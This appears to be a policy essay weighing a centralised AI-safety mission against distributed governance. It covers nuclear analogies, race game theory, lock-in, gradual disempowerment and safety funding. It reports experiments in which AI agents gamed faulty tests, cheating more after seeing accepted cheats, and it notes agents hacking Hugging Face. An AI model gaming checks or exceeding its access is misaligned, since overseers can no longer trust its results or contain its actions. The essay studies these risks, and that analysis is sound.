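Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure how close AI is to automating research. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, because such results go out of date within months. If AI does automate research, institutions will still change slowly but will have much less time to do so.

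### Is AI like the bomb?

Supporters of a single mission often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a US Energy Department post: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, thinks the nuclear comparison has won out over at least fifty others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point to several differences, which count against different kinds of mission.

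The Manhattan Project had a single clear goal, to build a bomb, while people who want to make AI safe still disagree about what the main danger is. That disagreement counts against any single mission, open or secret, because its director would have to bet most of the money on one view of the problem. It counts less against a mission with a narrow, testable goal, such as building a data centre that foreign spies can't break into.

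Large projects are also hard to redirect. The Diff's *Longreads Open Thread* summarises an engineering history by Brian Potter, who attributes the bomb project's early speed to the race with Germany. Later, officials also wanted to avoid having spent unprecedented sums on a project that contributed nothing to the war. The managers of an open AI mission could feel similar pressure.

According to *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024), a government monopoly on AI was already out of reach by 2024 because private companies employed the main developers, owned the intellectual property and provided most of the investment.

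The historian Adam Tooze thinks the most important difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is how they are financed. In *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter quoting his Financial Times column from the day before, Tooze (2026) notes that cancelling the Manhattan Project wouldn't have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom now might. In the full column, he describes the bomb project as a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of the search and advertising business and now depends on Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about existential risk, people suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their own companies.

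That rules out copying how the Manhattan Project was run, but it is also a reason for some kind of public mission, since a public laboratory doesn't have to satisfy investors. It would still face commercial pressure, though. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the US spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, a few hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. A supposedly temporary mission could also create an industry that needs it to go on.

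Gibbons finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful as a warning about giving one person so much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, a released model does harm later, through the people who use it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology, too different from nuclear technology to base policy on the analogy.

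If millions of people have the AI tool, that counts mainly against a secret, weapons-style mission. Banks, hospitals and software maintainers would all need to know how the tool can fail, and a secret laboratory couldn't tell them. An open mission could publish its tests and give away defensive software. Even that wouldn't be enough, because somebody would still have to install the software and train the staff.

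The comparison can also make AI seem less dangerous than it is. Tooze points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. The hydrogen bomb of the 1950s was the first to threaten humanity as a whole. Tooze also thinks people find such comparisons comforting because they know how the earlier events turned out.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, since people can learn from policies that failed. Secrecy is a good example. Toby Ord, one of the scholars in the review, describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He expects a secret AI project to leak too, which would leave rivals close behind and little time for safety research. ZNetwork's *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* emphasises that wartime secrecy also suppressed dissent among the atomic scientists. Neither problem would apply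 to a project run as openly as the Human Genome Project.

### What the alternative would look like

Some critics object to central control itself. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argued that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. They preferred a variety of approaches that help people work together. Two of them, Weyl and Evans, later helped write the reverse alignment essay.

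Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks. An electricity company might, for example, let an AI decide which power stations to run each hour. Without a central mission, several institutions would each deal with part of the problem.

Different funders would pay for competing kinds of research. One might support RESI's search for precise definitions of safety, while another might pay engineers to attack a copy of the grid's control system. Funders can also work together, as two foundations and a government are doing to back a new institute for AI research and policy in the Global South, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *As World Leaders Gather at the UN*.

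If ten independent groups each had a 15% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

A single mission would need to be very good to match the chance that at least one of several separate groups succeeds. But the groups might all share the same mistaken assumption and fail together. And if the problem needs more staff or compute than any one group can afford, each group's chance of success could be close to zero.

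The electricity regulator could require the company to keep enough trained staff to run the grid without AI for three days, and to rehearse doing so. Private standards can also become almost compulsory. In the 1890s Underwriters Laboratories began certifying products as safe. Insurers, retailers and building codes then relied on its standards, so manufacturers had to meet them to sell their products.

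Liability would give the company and its AI supplier a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator had foreseen, and courts can act without waiting for a new law. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 American copyright cases over generative AI. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight of them and began the first in 2022, so litigation isn't quick. These cases also concern the use of people's work rather than safety.

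Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has a tenth of the incentive it needs to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help only if some insurer could pay for the damage the company couldn't cover.

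Other defences would protect the grid from people who misuse AI. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which criminals send to trick people into giving up their passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but email filters and web browsers can catch many of the attacks. These defences work whichever model the criminal used, including one whose owner had removed its safeguards.

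States and cities could try different rules and compare the results. New York has imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new data centres, which should allow a comparison of its electricity bills with those in neighbouring states. Faster, Please!'s *Week In Review #41* objects that opposition to data centres will make them slower and more expensive to build, which will please Chinese AI companies. The whole country would bear any such delay or expense, though only New York voted for the rule. A year may also be too short to learn much, since large data centres take a long time to plan and build.

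### Problems that belong to nobody

Supporters of a mission can accept nearly all of this and still say it leaves out the problems they care about most. A hospital regulator can't protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, and New York can't inspect a data centre in China. If 49 states banned the release of a dangerous model's weights, a company in the fiftieth could still put them online for everyone.

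Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, adds a reason to deal with the developers directly. Tallarita finds that the atomic scientists' reasons for continuing their work closely resemble those of AI developers today, and argues that this makes superintelligence extremely likely if it is technically possible. If so, better email filters and hospital trials are worth having, but somebody also has to prepare for superintelligence itself.

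National policy can also be too fragmented. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby says American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and preserve innovation. These goals partly conflict, and Mallaby thinks piecemeal measures won't reconcile them. But he also thinks the winner may be the country that makes the best use of AI across its economy, which is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues think matters.

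Many supporters of resilience also want coordination. In a survey in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), the vast majority of responding experts wanted a "highly coordinated resilience infrastructure". Weyl and colleagues reject a single project but call for coordinated investments.

The choice therefore depends on how each danger spreads. Local trials suit school rules and hospital tools, because mistakes there mostly stay local and people can correct them. They are poorly suited to securing model weights or running international inspections, where one failure can affect everyone. A small public mission could take on those shared problems and leave the rest to other institutions. Kapoor and colleagues' four main claims don't rule this out.

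Their complaint about resilience also partly supports the case for a mission. The world already has thousands of regulators, foundations, courts and local governments, yet resilience remains the most neglected defence. A mission might neglect it too, especially if engineers ran it, but a particular official would at least be responsible for the failure.

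## Could an unplanned arrangement settle in first?

Regulators, insurers and courts can each deal with part of the problem, but nobody designs the combined result. Meanwhile, companies are signing contracts, ministries are handing work to AI and students are choosing careers around it. Together, these decisions could produce a lasting arrangement that nobody chose.

The claim is that habits, contracts, laws and balances of power may become fixed around AI before anyone has chosen them, and will then be hard to change even if most people would prefer something else. Such an arrangement is an equilibrium, because each party would lose by abandoning it alone. For example, the voluntary White House accord, under which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, could become the permanent standard just because insurers and investors had organised their work around it.

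An equilibrium isn't always bad. English spelling is an equilibrium that nobody planned and few people admire, but it does little harm. Calling an arrangement locked in is a stronger claim than calling it an equilibrium, because it means the arrangement has become very difficult or impossible to reverse.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two AI developers each choose between care and speed. The table gives one developer's payoff, and its rival faces the same numbers.

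| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

If both are careful, neither wants to switch, because switching would cut its payoff from 4 to 3. If both are fast, neither wants to switch either, because being careful alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. So the two can get stuck at 2 each, even though both would prefer 4.

Which way they go depends on what they expect. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* on average, and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Care pays better only if

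4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* > 2/3.

A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to choose speed or care will therefore choose speed. A government could persuade it to choose care with a subsidy that makes up the difference of 2 − 3*p*. That is 0.5 at *p* = 1/2, but once both developers expect speed, *p* is 0 and the subsidy has to be 2, four times as much. The case for acting early is that the required subsidy rises as developers come to expect speed.

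The government could also stop paying once both developers expected care, since care would then earn 4 and speed only 3. A guarantee might cost even less. If the government promised slightly more than 2 to any developer that was careful while its rival was fast, both would choose care, and the government would never have to pay. Deposit insurance stops bank runs in much the same way. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses a bank run as an example of a self-fulfilling belief, since a bank can fail just because its customers expect it to. But a guarantee for AI developers would work only if officials could tell whether a developer had been careful.

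### When acting early isn't enough

Now suppose a lone fast developer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it captures the whole market. Speed is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is 2 − *p* more than care. This difference is always positive, so speed is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers would still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but neither has a reason to be careful.

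| Chance that the rival is careful | Subsidy needed when a lone fast developer gets 3 | Subsidy needed when it gets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | None | 1 |

Acting early makes the subsidy somewhat cheaper, but the government can never stop paying it, because even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful needs a subsidy of 1 and goes back to speed when the money ends. Enforcement would work better. A fine of more than 2 for choosing speed makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, and a fine of 1.5 is enough if the rival is more likely than not to be careful. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the fines have to be twice as large.

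Developers who expect to compete for years can also punish each other by going fast in the next round. That threat means little to a developer who thinks winning this round would end the competition.

So it matters a great deal which game governments and companies are in. The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* names the harsher game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that governments and companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes the growing risks of misuse and misalignment.

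*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is optimistic that states could avoid a race to superintelligence. It argues that the winner might still face a war or lose control of the AI, so a state that trusted its rival to hold back would want to hold back too. In the paper's example, restraint by both is worth 10 to each, a race is worth 1 to each, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes clear which is meant.) With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side will hold back is above 1/9, so inspections could be far from perfect.

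The 10 does most of the work there. A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the payoffs from the risk of catastrophe instead. Call the gain from winning *W*, the loss from a catastrophe *D* and the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes one *q*. Pausing together is worth 0. A country whose rival has paused would rather pause too if

*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

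If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

This shows that a stable pause is possible, but it may still be hard to reach. The post also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that two countries racing have equal chances. Pausing is then the better choice only if the probability that the rival will pause is above (1 − *q*)*W* ÷ *qD*, where *q* is the risk of catastrophe, *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that puts the risk at 10% would have to be certain that its rival will pause, while one that puts it at 20% would need a probability above 44%. Both countries also have to think the risk is high enough. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 5%, the second would still prefer to build.

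### Experiments with people and with AI agents

People seem to react to what a rival has just done. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an imaginary AI race. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player one and a half steps, but added to the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

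The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players didn't choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them. Early choices might set a pattern, or some players might just have been more reckless from the start.

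AI agents copy each other too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

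Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their submissions. When that record showed a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop the cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

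Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Timing also mattered in a separate experiment with teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record contained no judgement of the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed that it had already been accepted.

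That last result resembles the argument for acting early, but the experiments are weak evidence about societies. About 80% of the agents used the same OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. A teammate's cheat also contained working code, so some agents may have copied a method rather than followed a norm.

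The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. In one experiment, agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. People in a settled arrangement often have jobs or investments that depend on it, but none of these agents had any that depended on cheating. The results are much more useful to anyone planning a research project with teams of AI agents.

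### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how an unplanned arrangement could leave people with little power even if no AI ever tried to seize it. The paper starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they need people to run. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary to them. If AI does people's work, they stop being necessary, and their votes and purchases count for less too.

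About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages. If AI took over the work, more of the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that insisted that people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Expectations could speed this up. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then need AI to do the accounts.

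Ideas that ruined the people who believed them have tended to disappear with their communities, which naturally limited how harmful culture could become. AI could spread ideas without depending on human believers. A small early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, those posts became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

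Fixing one system can weaken another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would have enough to live on, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A country that limited AI to avoid this might fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Alignment alone wouldn't stop it, because each AI could be doing what its user wanted.

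The process may also be hard to notice at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. The workers who delegate most may therefore seem to be gaining influence.

These pressures call for different policies. Competition between companies looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm gains by replacing its staff whether or not its rivals do the same, so only enforceable rules would hold it back. Career choice is closer to the game in which care can sustain itself, so a credible early promise to keep employing accountants might be enough to keep students entering the profession.

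*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) concentrates on the state. Dean Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but wrote the post in August as a personal view. Ball worries that in any state, with or without a national AGI project, AI could replace the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation governments have always needed, with data centres supplying the revenue. People might still vote but have little power. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist on paper but that nobody can defend.

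Ball argues for a balance of power, in which no company, government or small group can dominate the rest. Ball doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because any malicious person could then do enormous harm. Some risks require collective action, but Ball wants it to be as narrow and modest as possible. That might allow a small public mission, but hardly one that gave a single government the most powerful AI.

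### What oil states show

Some countries already get most of their money from oil rather than from their people's work. Many of them neglect their citizens, since better schools don't produce more oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these countries to predict what governments will do when AI supplies the money.

But the results vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge for decades. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway saved its oil money in a fund worth over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic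 did not.

That is a good reason to strengthen institutions before the AI money arrives. It also counts against any claim that governments inevitably abandon people whose taxes they don't need. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, and even an autocrat may pay for clinics to avoid a revolt. There is no precedent for a government that can do without its people's taxes, labour and obedience all at once.

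### Would people push back?

Jedlička thinks accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* portray people as too passive. These accounts include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out most of the feedback that would slow or reverse the decline. People who dislike what AI is doing to them will organise, as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. The US, the EU and China also have very different institutions, so a single worldwide arrangement is less likely than several competing ones.

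Protest doesn't always work, though. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect on the industry. The writers had power because studios needed their scripts, and workers lose that power as AI learns to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest. So resistance is more likely to succeed early.

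The history of railways is more encouraging. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty gauges (distances between the rails). A railway that changed its gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, so each had a reason to keep the gauge it had. But the war and the Union's victory pushed the country towards one standard. Once railways across the South all expected the change, none wanted to be left out, and over two days in 1886 they moved the rails on thousands of miles of track.

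The railways could agree to change gauge because almost all of them would gain. Slaveholders stood to lose a great deal from abolition, and ending slavery in the United States took a war. A poor technical standard for AI might be as easy to replace as a gauge, but a government that no longer needed its citizens would have much more to lose from reform.

### Who could choose a different arrangement?

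*On the emergence of history's reins* distinguishes deliberate steering from forces that nobody chose, such as competition and the spread of ideas. One of its examples is factory farming, which grew out of many separate decisions to buy meat and which many people find repugnant.

The essay calls the point at which deliberate steering takes over the "Choice Transition". For this transition to happen, a person, group or coalition with enough power must be able to foresee new forces, care about the distant future, and coordinate well enough to act. The world falls far short of all these conditions. Past attempts to steer history include the abolition of slavery, the rise of communism and the founding of the United Nations. Some achieved a lot, but all had important effects that their supporters didn't foresee.

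AI could bring the transition closer by improving forecasts, or by negotiating agreements and verifying compliance without revealing countries' secrets. It could also make competition so intense that organisations with any aim besides growth fall behind. If AI automates research, all of this could happen quickly.

A mission that produced better forecasts and inspection tools would therefore help people choose, even before it solved alignment. But the transition is not necessarily good, because a dictator or a misaligned AI could do the steering instead of a well-informed democracy, and whoever did it might keep control permanently.

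### The danger of planning too early

People can also get stuck with a poor choice that they made deliberately but too soon. In 1846, Britain's Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges by choosing the narrower one, which Britain still uses. Its commissioners had favoured that gauge mainly because most existing track used it, although broad-gauge trains had done better in trials.

Rules for AI could go out of date much faster, as limits based on GPT-4 already have. That is one reason Winter and Bullock would build governments' expertise first and postpone strict rules. If a mission picked one approach to alignment and trained thousands of people in it, their careers would depend on that approach, and it might be just as hard to abandon.

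AI could also make a bad plan last much longer than Parliament ever could. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government might enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI whose goal is to uphold the constitution.
2. It gives that AGI control over the police and the armed forces, or builds military and police AIs that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
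4. It regularly reloads the original to check that newer versions still have the same goal.

Plans have usually ended because the planners died and their successors disagreed, but a plan enforced by an AGI wouldn't end that way. An AGI that enforced the American constitution without its later amendments would still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. Two countries could also have an AGI enforce a treaty between them, which might prevent a war but would preserve any mistakes in the treaty.

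Expiry dates are one protection. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. In the first version of the developers' game, a temporary subsidy could be enough, because developers would still benefit from being careful after it ended. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, they would go back to racing as soon as enforcement lapsed, and might start preparing well before then. Rules against that kind of race need regular review more than an expiry date.

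Waiting is also risky, because unplanned arrangements become harder to change in the meantime. This is a reason to take reversible measures early, such as better information, trained inspectors and time-limited guarantees. It is a much weaker reason to choose a permanent world order now.

### How to tell a passing arrangement from lock-in

In the developers' game, two fast developers are stuck but not locked in, because anyone who can pay each of them slightly more than 2 can still change the outcome. They would become locked in if that price kept rising, for example because they had built factories and signed contracts that depended on speed, or if nobody willing to pay had the money.

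Forethought favours defining a feature of society as locked in once the range of ways it could plausibly turn out in the long run has become much narrower. This includes cases where rulers could change their minds but almost certainly won't. However, the definition has no sharp boundary, and people may not recognise that lock-in has happened until much later.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence and also permanently lost any realistic way to get it back. A company that lets AI make all its investments meets the first condition within that company, but not the second if its managers can switch the system off and hire analysts.

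These tests suggest some questions to ask about a real arrangement.

| Question | Sign of a passing arrangement | Sign of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to change? | The cost is steady or falling | The cost is rising faster than anyone's ability to pay it |
| Does the alternative still exist? | People still have the skills and equipment for it | The skills have gone, or something is public that nobody can recall |
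| Do those in charge still need the people who object? | Yes, for their work, taxes, votes or obedience | No |
| What happens after a shock, such as a lost election? | The arrangement is open to negotiation | The same rules or rulers survive every shock |

By these tests, the White House accord is a passing arrangement, since Congress could replace it with a law. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model can't be undone, even if every government later agrees that it was a mistake. A police force run by AI is harder to classify, because it would be reversible while courts could still order changes and trained officers could take over, but much less so once the officers had gone.

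Past changes in society don't guarantee future ones. Forethought compares society to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Those figures would measure how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. The best way to find out is to try working without AI. For example, a tax office could have its staff do so for one week every year and record whether it gets harder from year to year.

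## Would more money and people produce the answers in time?

Most proposals for a mission assume that more money and staff would bring answers sooner. Private donors are already supplying much more money, so there is some evidence about what it can buy.

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

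Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Several of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The total also leaves out AI companies' own safety teams and most government spending.

Four technology companies could spend roughly $650 billion on AI infrastructure this year, about 350 times the funding for safety. That exaggerates the gap, because data centres also serve customers. But if only a tenth of the $650 billion went on making models stronger, the ratio would still be 35 to 1. The gap may have narrowed slightly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a little slower than safety funding grew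 this year.

The field is also small. Qureshi (2026) estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 at its peak. A budget of $130 billion a year would come to about $43 million for each of 3,000 people, so a mission with that budget would have to spend heavily on chips and buildings, or recruit people who now do other work.

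### Money promised and money granted

Much of the money in the headlines hasn't been paid out. In March, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, pledged $1 billion (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By late September it had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, including medicine, and had paid out nearly $200 million. In June it was finalising over $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but Manifund found that the foundation still hadn't published a list of them by November.

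| Source | Promised or expected | What outsiders can trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $1 billion within a year | Nearly $200 million paid out by late September |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Grants of about $530 million, some spread over several years |
| Navigation Fund | $20 million a year | Apparently nothing |
| New fortunes from AI companies, all causes | About $40 billion a year | Too early to tell |

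The Coefficient figure combines its public database with three large grants that the database leaves out, so the true total is probably higher.

The $40 billion is a projection. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, starts from an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, the annual total would be about $37 billion. Most would presumably go to causes other than AI safety, but a 5% share would double that field's present funding. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

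Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies depends, awkwardly, on what those companies are worth. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of the two main outside groups OpenAI asked to analyse the breach was Redwood Research, a lab funded largely by grants from Coefficient.

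Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That seems partly right, since a stall would leave more time for research, but researchers would lose their salaries immediately and the existing models would remain. Taxes would be a steadier source of money, though a crash that large would reduce tax revenue too.

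### Is the field short of money or people?

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. The 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety, so each staff member has to place around $13 million this year. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes the same problem across the field and argues that small projects suffer most.

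Small projects also seem to be short of money. Grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for the $1 million it offered in its first round. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 got a grant, averaging about $30,000. Another $1 million or $2 million would have funded the rest of the endorsed projects, a small sum compared with Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution. A mission could fix this shortage almost immediately if it hired enough people to read the applications.

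Creating new research groups would take longer. Coefficient gives more now partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more to them than the same grant in two years. For a public mission, that favours modest early payments over a huge budget that arrives late.

### Is alignment a Manhattan Project away?

More staff help only if there is work for them to do. Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how easily researchers can divide a problem and work on the parts simultaneously. They argue that even if the US had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had an atomic bomb by 1935. Nobody knew then that the work would include separating isotopes and shaping explosives, so nobody could have hired teams to do it.

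By 1942 physicists had a list of such problems, and the Manhattan Project was on what Levin and Maas call the runway, the period when a massive engineering effort can finish the job within a few years. Governments can misjudge whether a project has reached that stage. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year pursuing something like AGI, with only a primitive idea of what it would take.

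In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the field hadn't reached the runway for building AGI, partly because of what well-informed people were doing. Almost no leading lab claimed to have a full plan, no AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year, and no government seemed to have started a sprint. They reasoned that the big technology companies would be spending far more if anyone had a convincing case that AGI was close. Those companies now spend far more, so by that test investors at least behave as if the runway for capabilities exists.

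Alignment mostly fails the same test. Resolution's founders describe their research programmes as bets that could each fail, and Byrd wrote in 2024 that researchers couldn't yet even define alignment. But the spending test is less informative for alignment because safety research is a public good, which companies might underfund even if they knew exactly how to do it.

Some of the work a mission would do is much closer to the runway than the rest:

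| Work | Could many more teams start now? | What extra money would mostly buy |
|---|---|---|
| Securing data centres against theft | Yes | Construction and engineers |
| Equipment for checking what chips are doing | Largely | Prototypes, and attempts to break them |
| Testing models for known kinds of misbehaviour | Yes | Computing power and testers |
| Explaining what happens inside a model | Partly, but researchers disagree about what would count as success | More methods to compare |
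| Defining alignment for superintelligence and showing that training achieves it | No | A few more good theorists and more independent attempts |

A $130 billion project could therefore make sense for the first two rows but be absurd for the last. Finishing the work in the first two rows wouldn't solve alignment, and a government that reported its progress in dollars or buildings could easily overlook that.

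Levin and Maas also consider that there may be no runway, because AGI could arrive through one final insight that costs almost nothing to apply. They think this would be surprising, since the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the genome and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. That is weak evidence, because they picked those examples for being large engineering projects. Alignment might be like a mathematical conjecture that one person proves after many others fail. If so, a mission would do better to fund several hundred unrelated attempts than one enormous laboratory.

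### Ten thousand ideas of the goal

A common objection to scaling up alignment research is that the researchers would be working toward different goals. They might be trying to make a model obey instructions, tell the truth or accept being switched off, and success at one needn't help with the others.

Coordination also gets harder much faster than the staff grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while ten thousand form about 50 million. A project can manage with far fewer conversations if the work is divided sensibly, but alignment research lacks such a division.

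Researchers disagree about whether past efforts helped. Buck, a commenter on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), thinks the large effort to work out the inner mechanisms of models was probably "pretty bad" for AI safety overall, because the people involved could have done something better. Other researchers assume the opposite, and Hammond's whole plan for interpretability is based on that assumption. Braun would like safety researchers to take on more ambitious problems, and thinks jobs and grants push them towards less risky ones. Both complaints suggest that a mission could easily hire thousands of people to do more of the research that is already fashionable.

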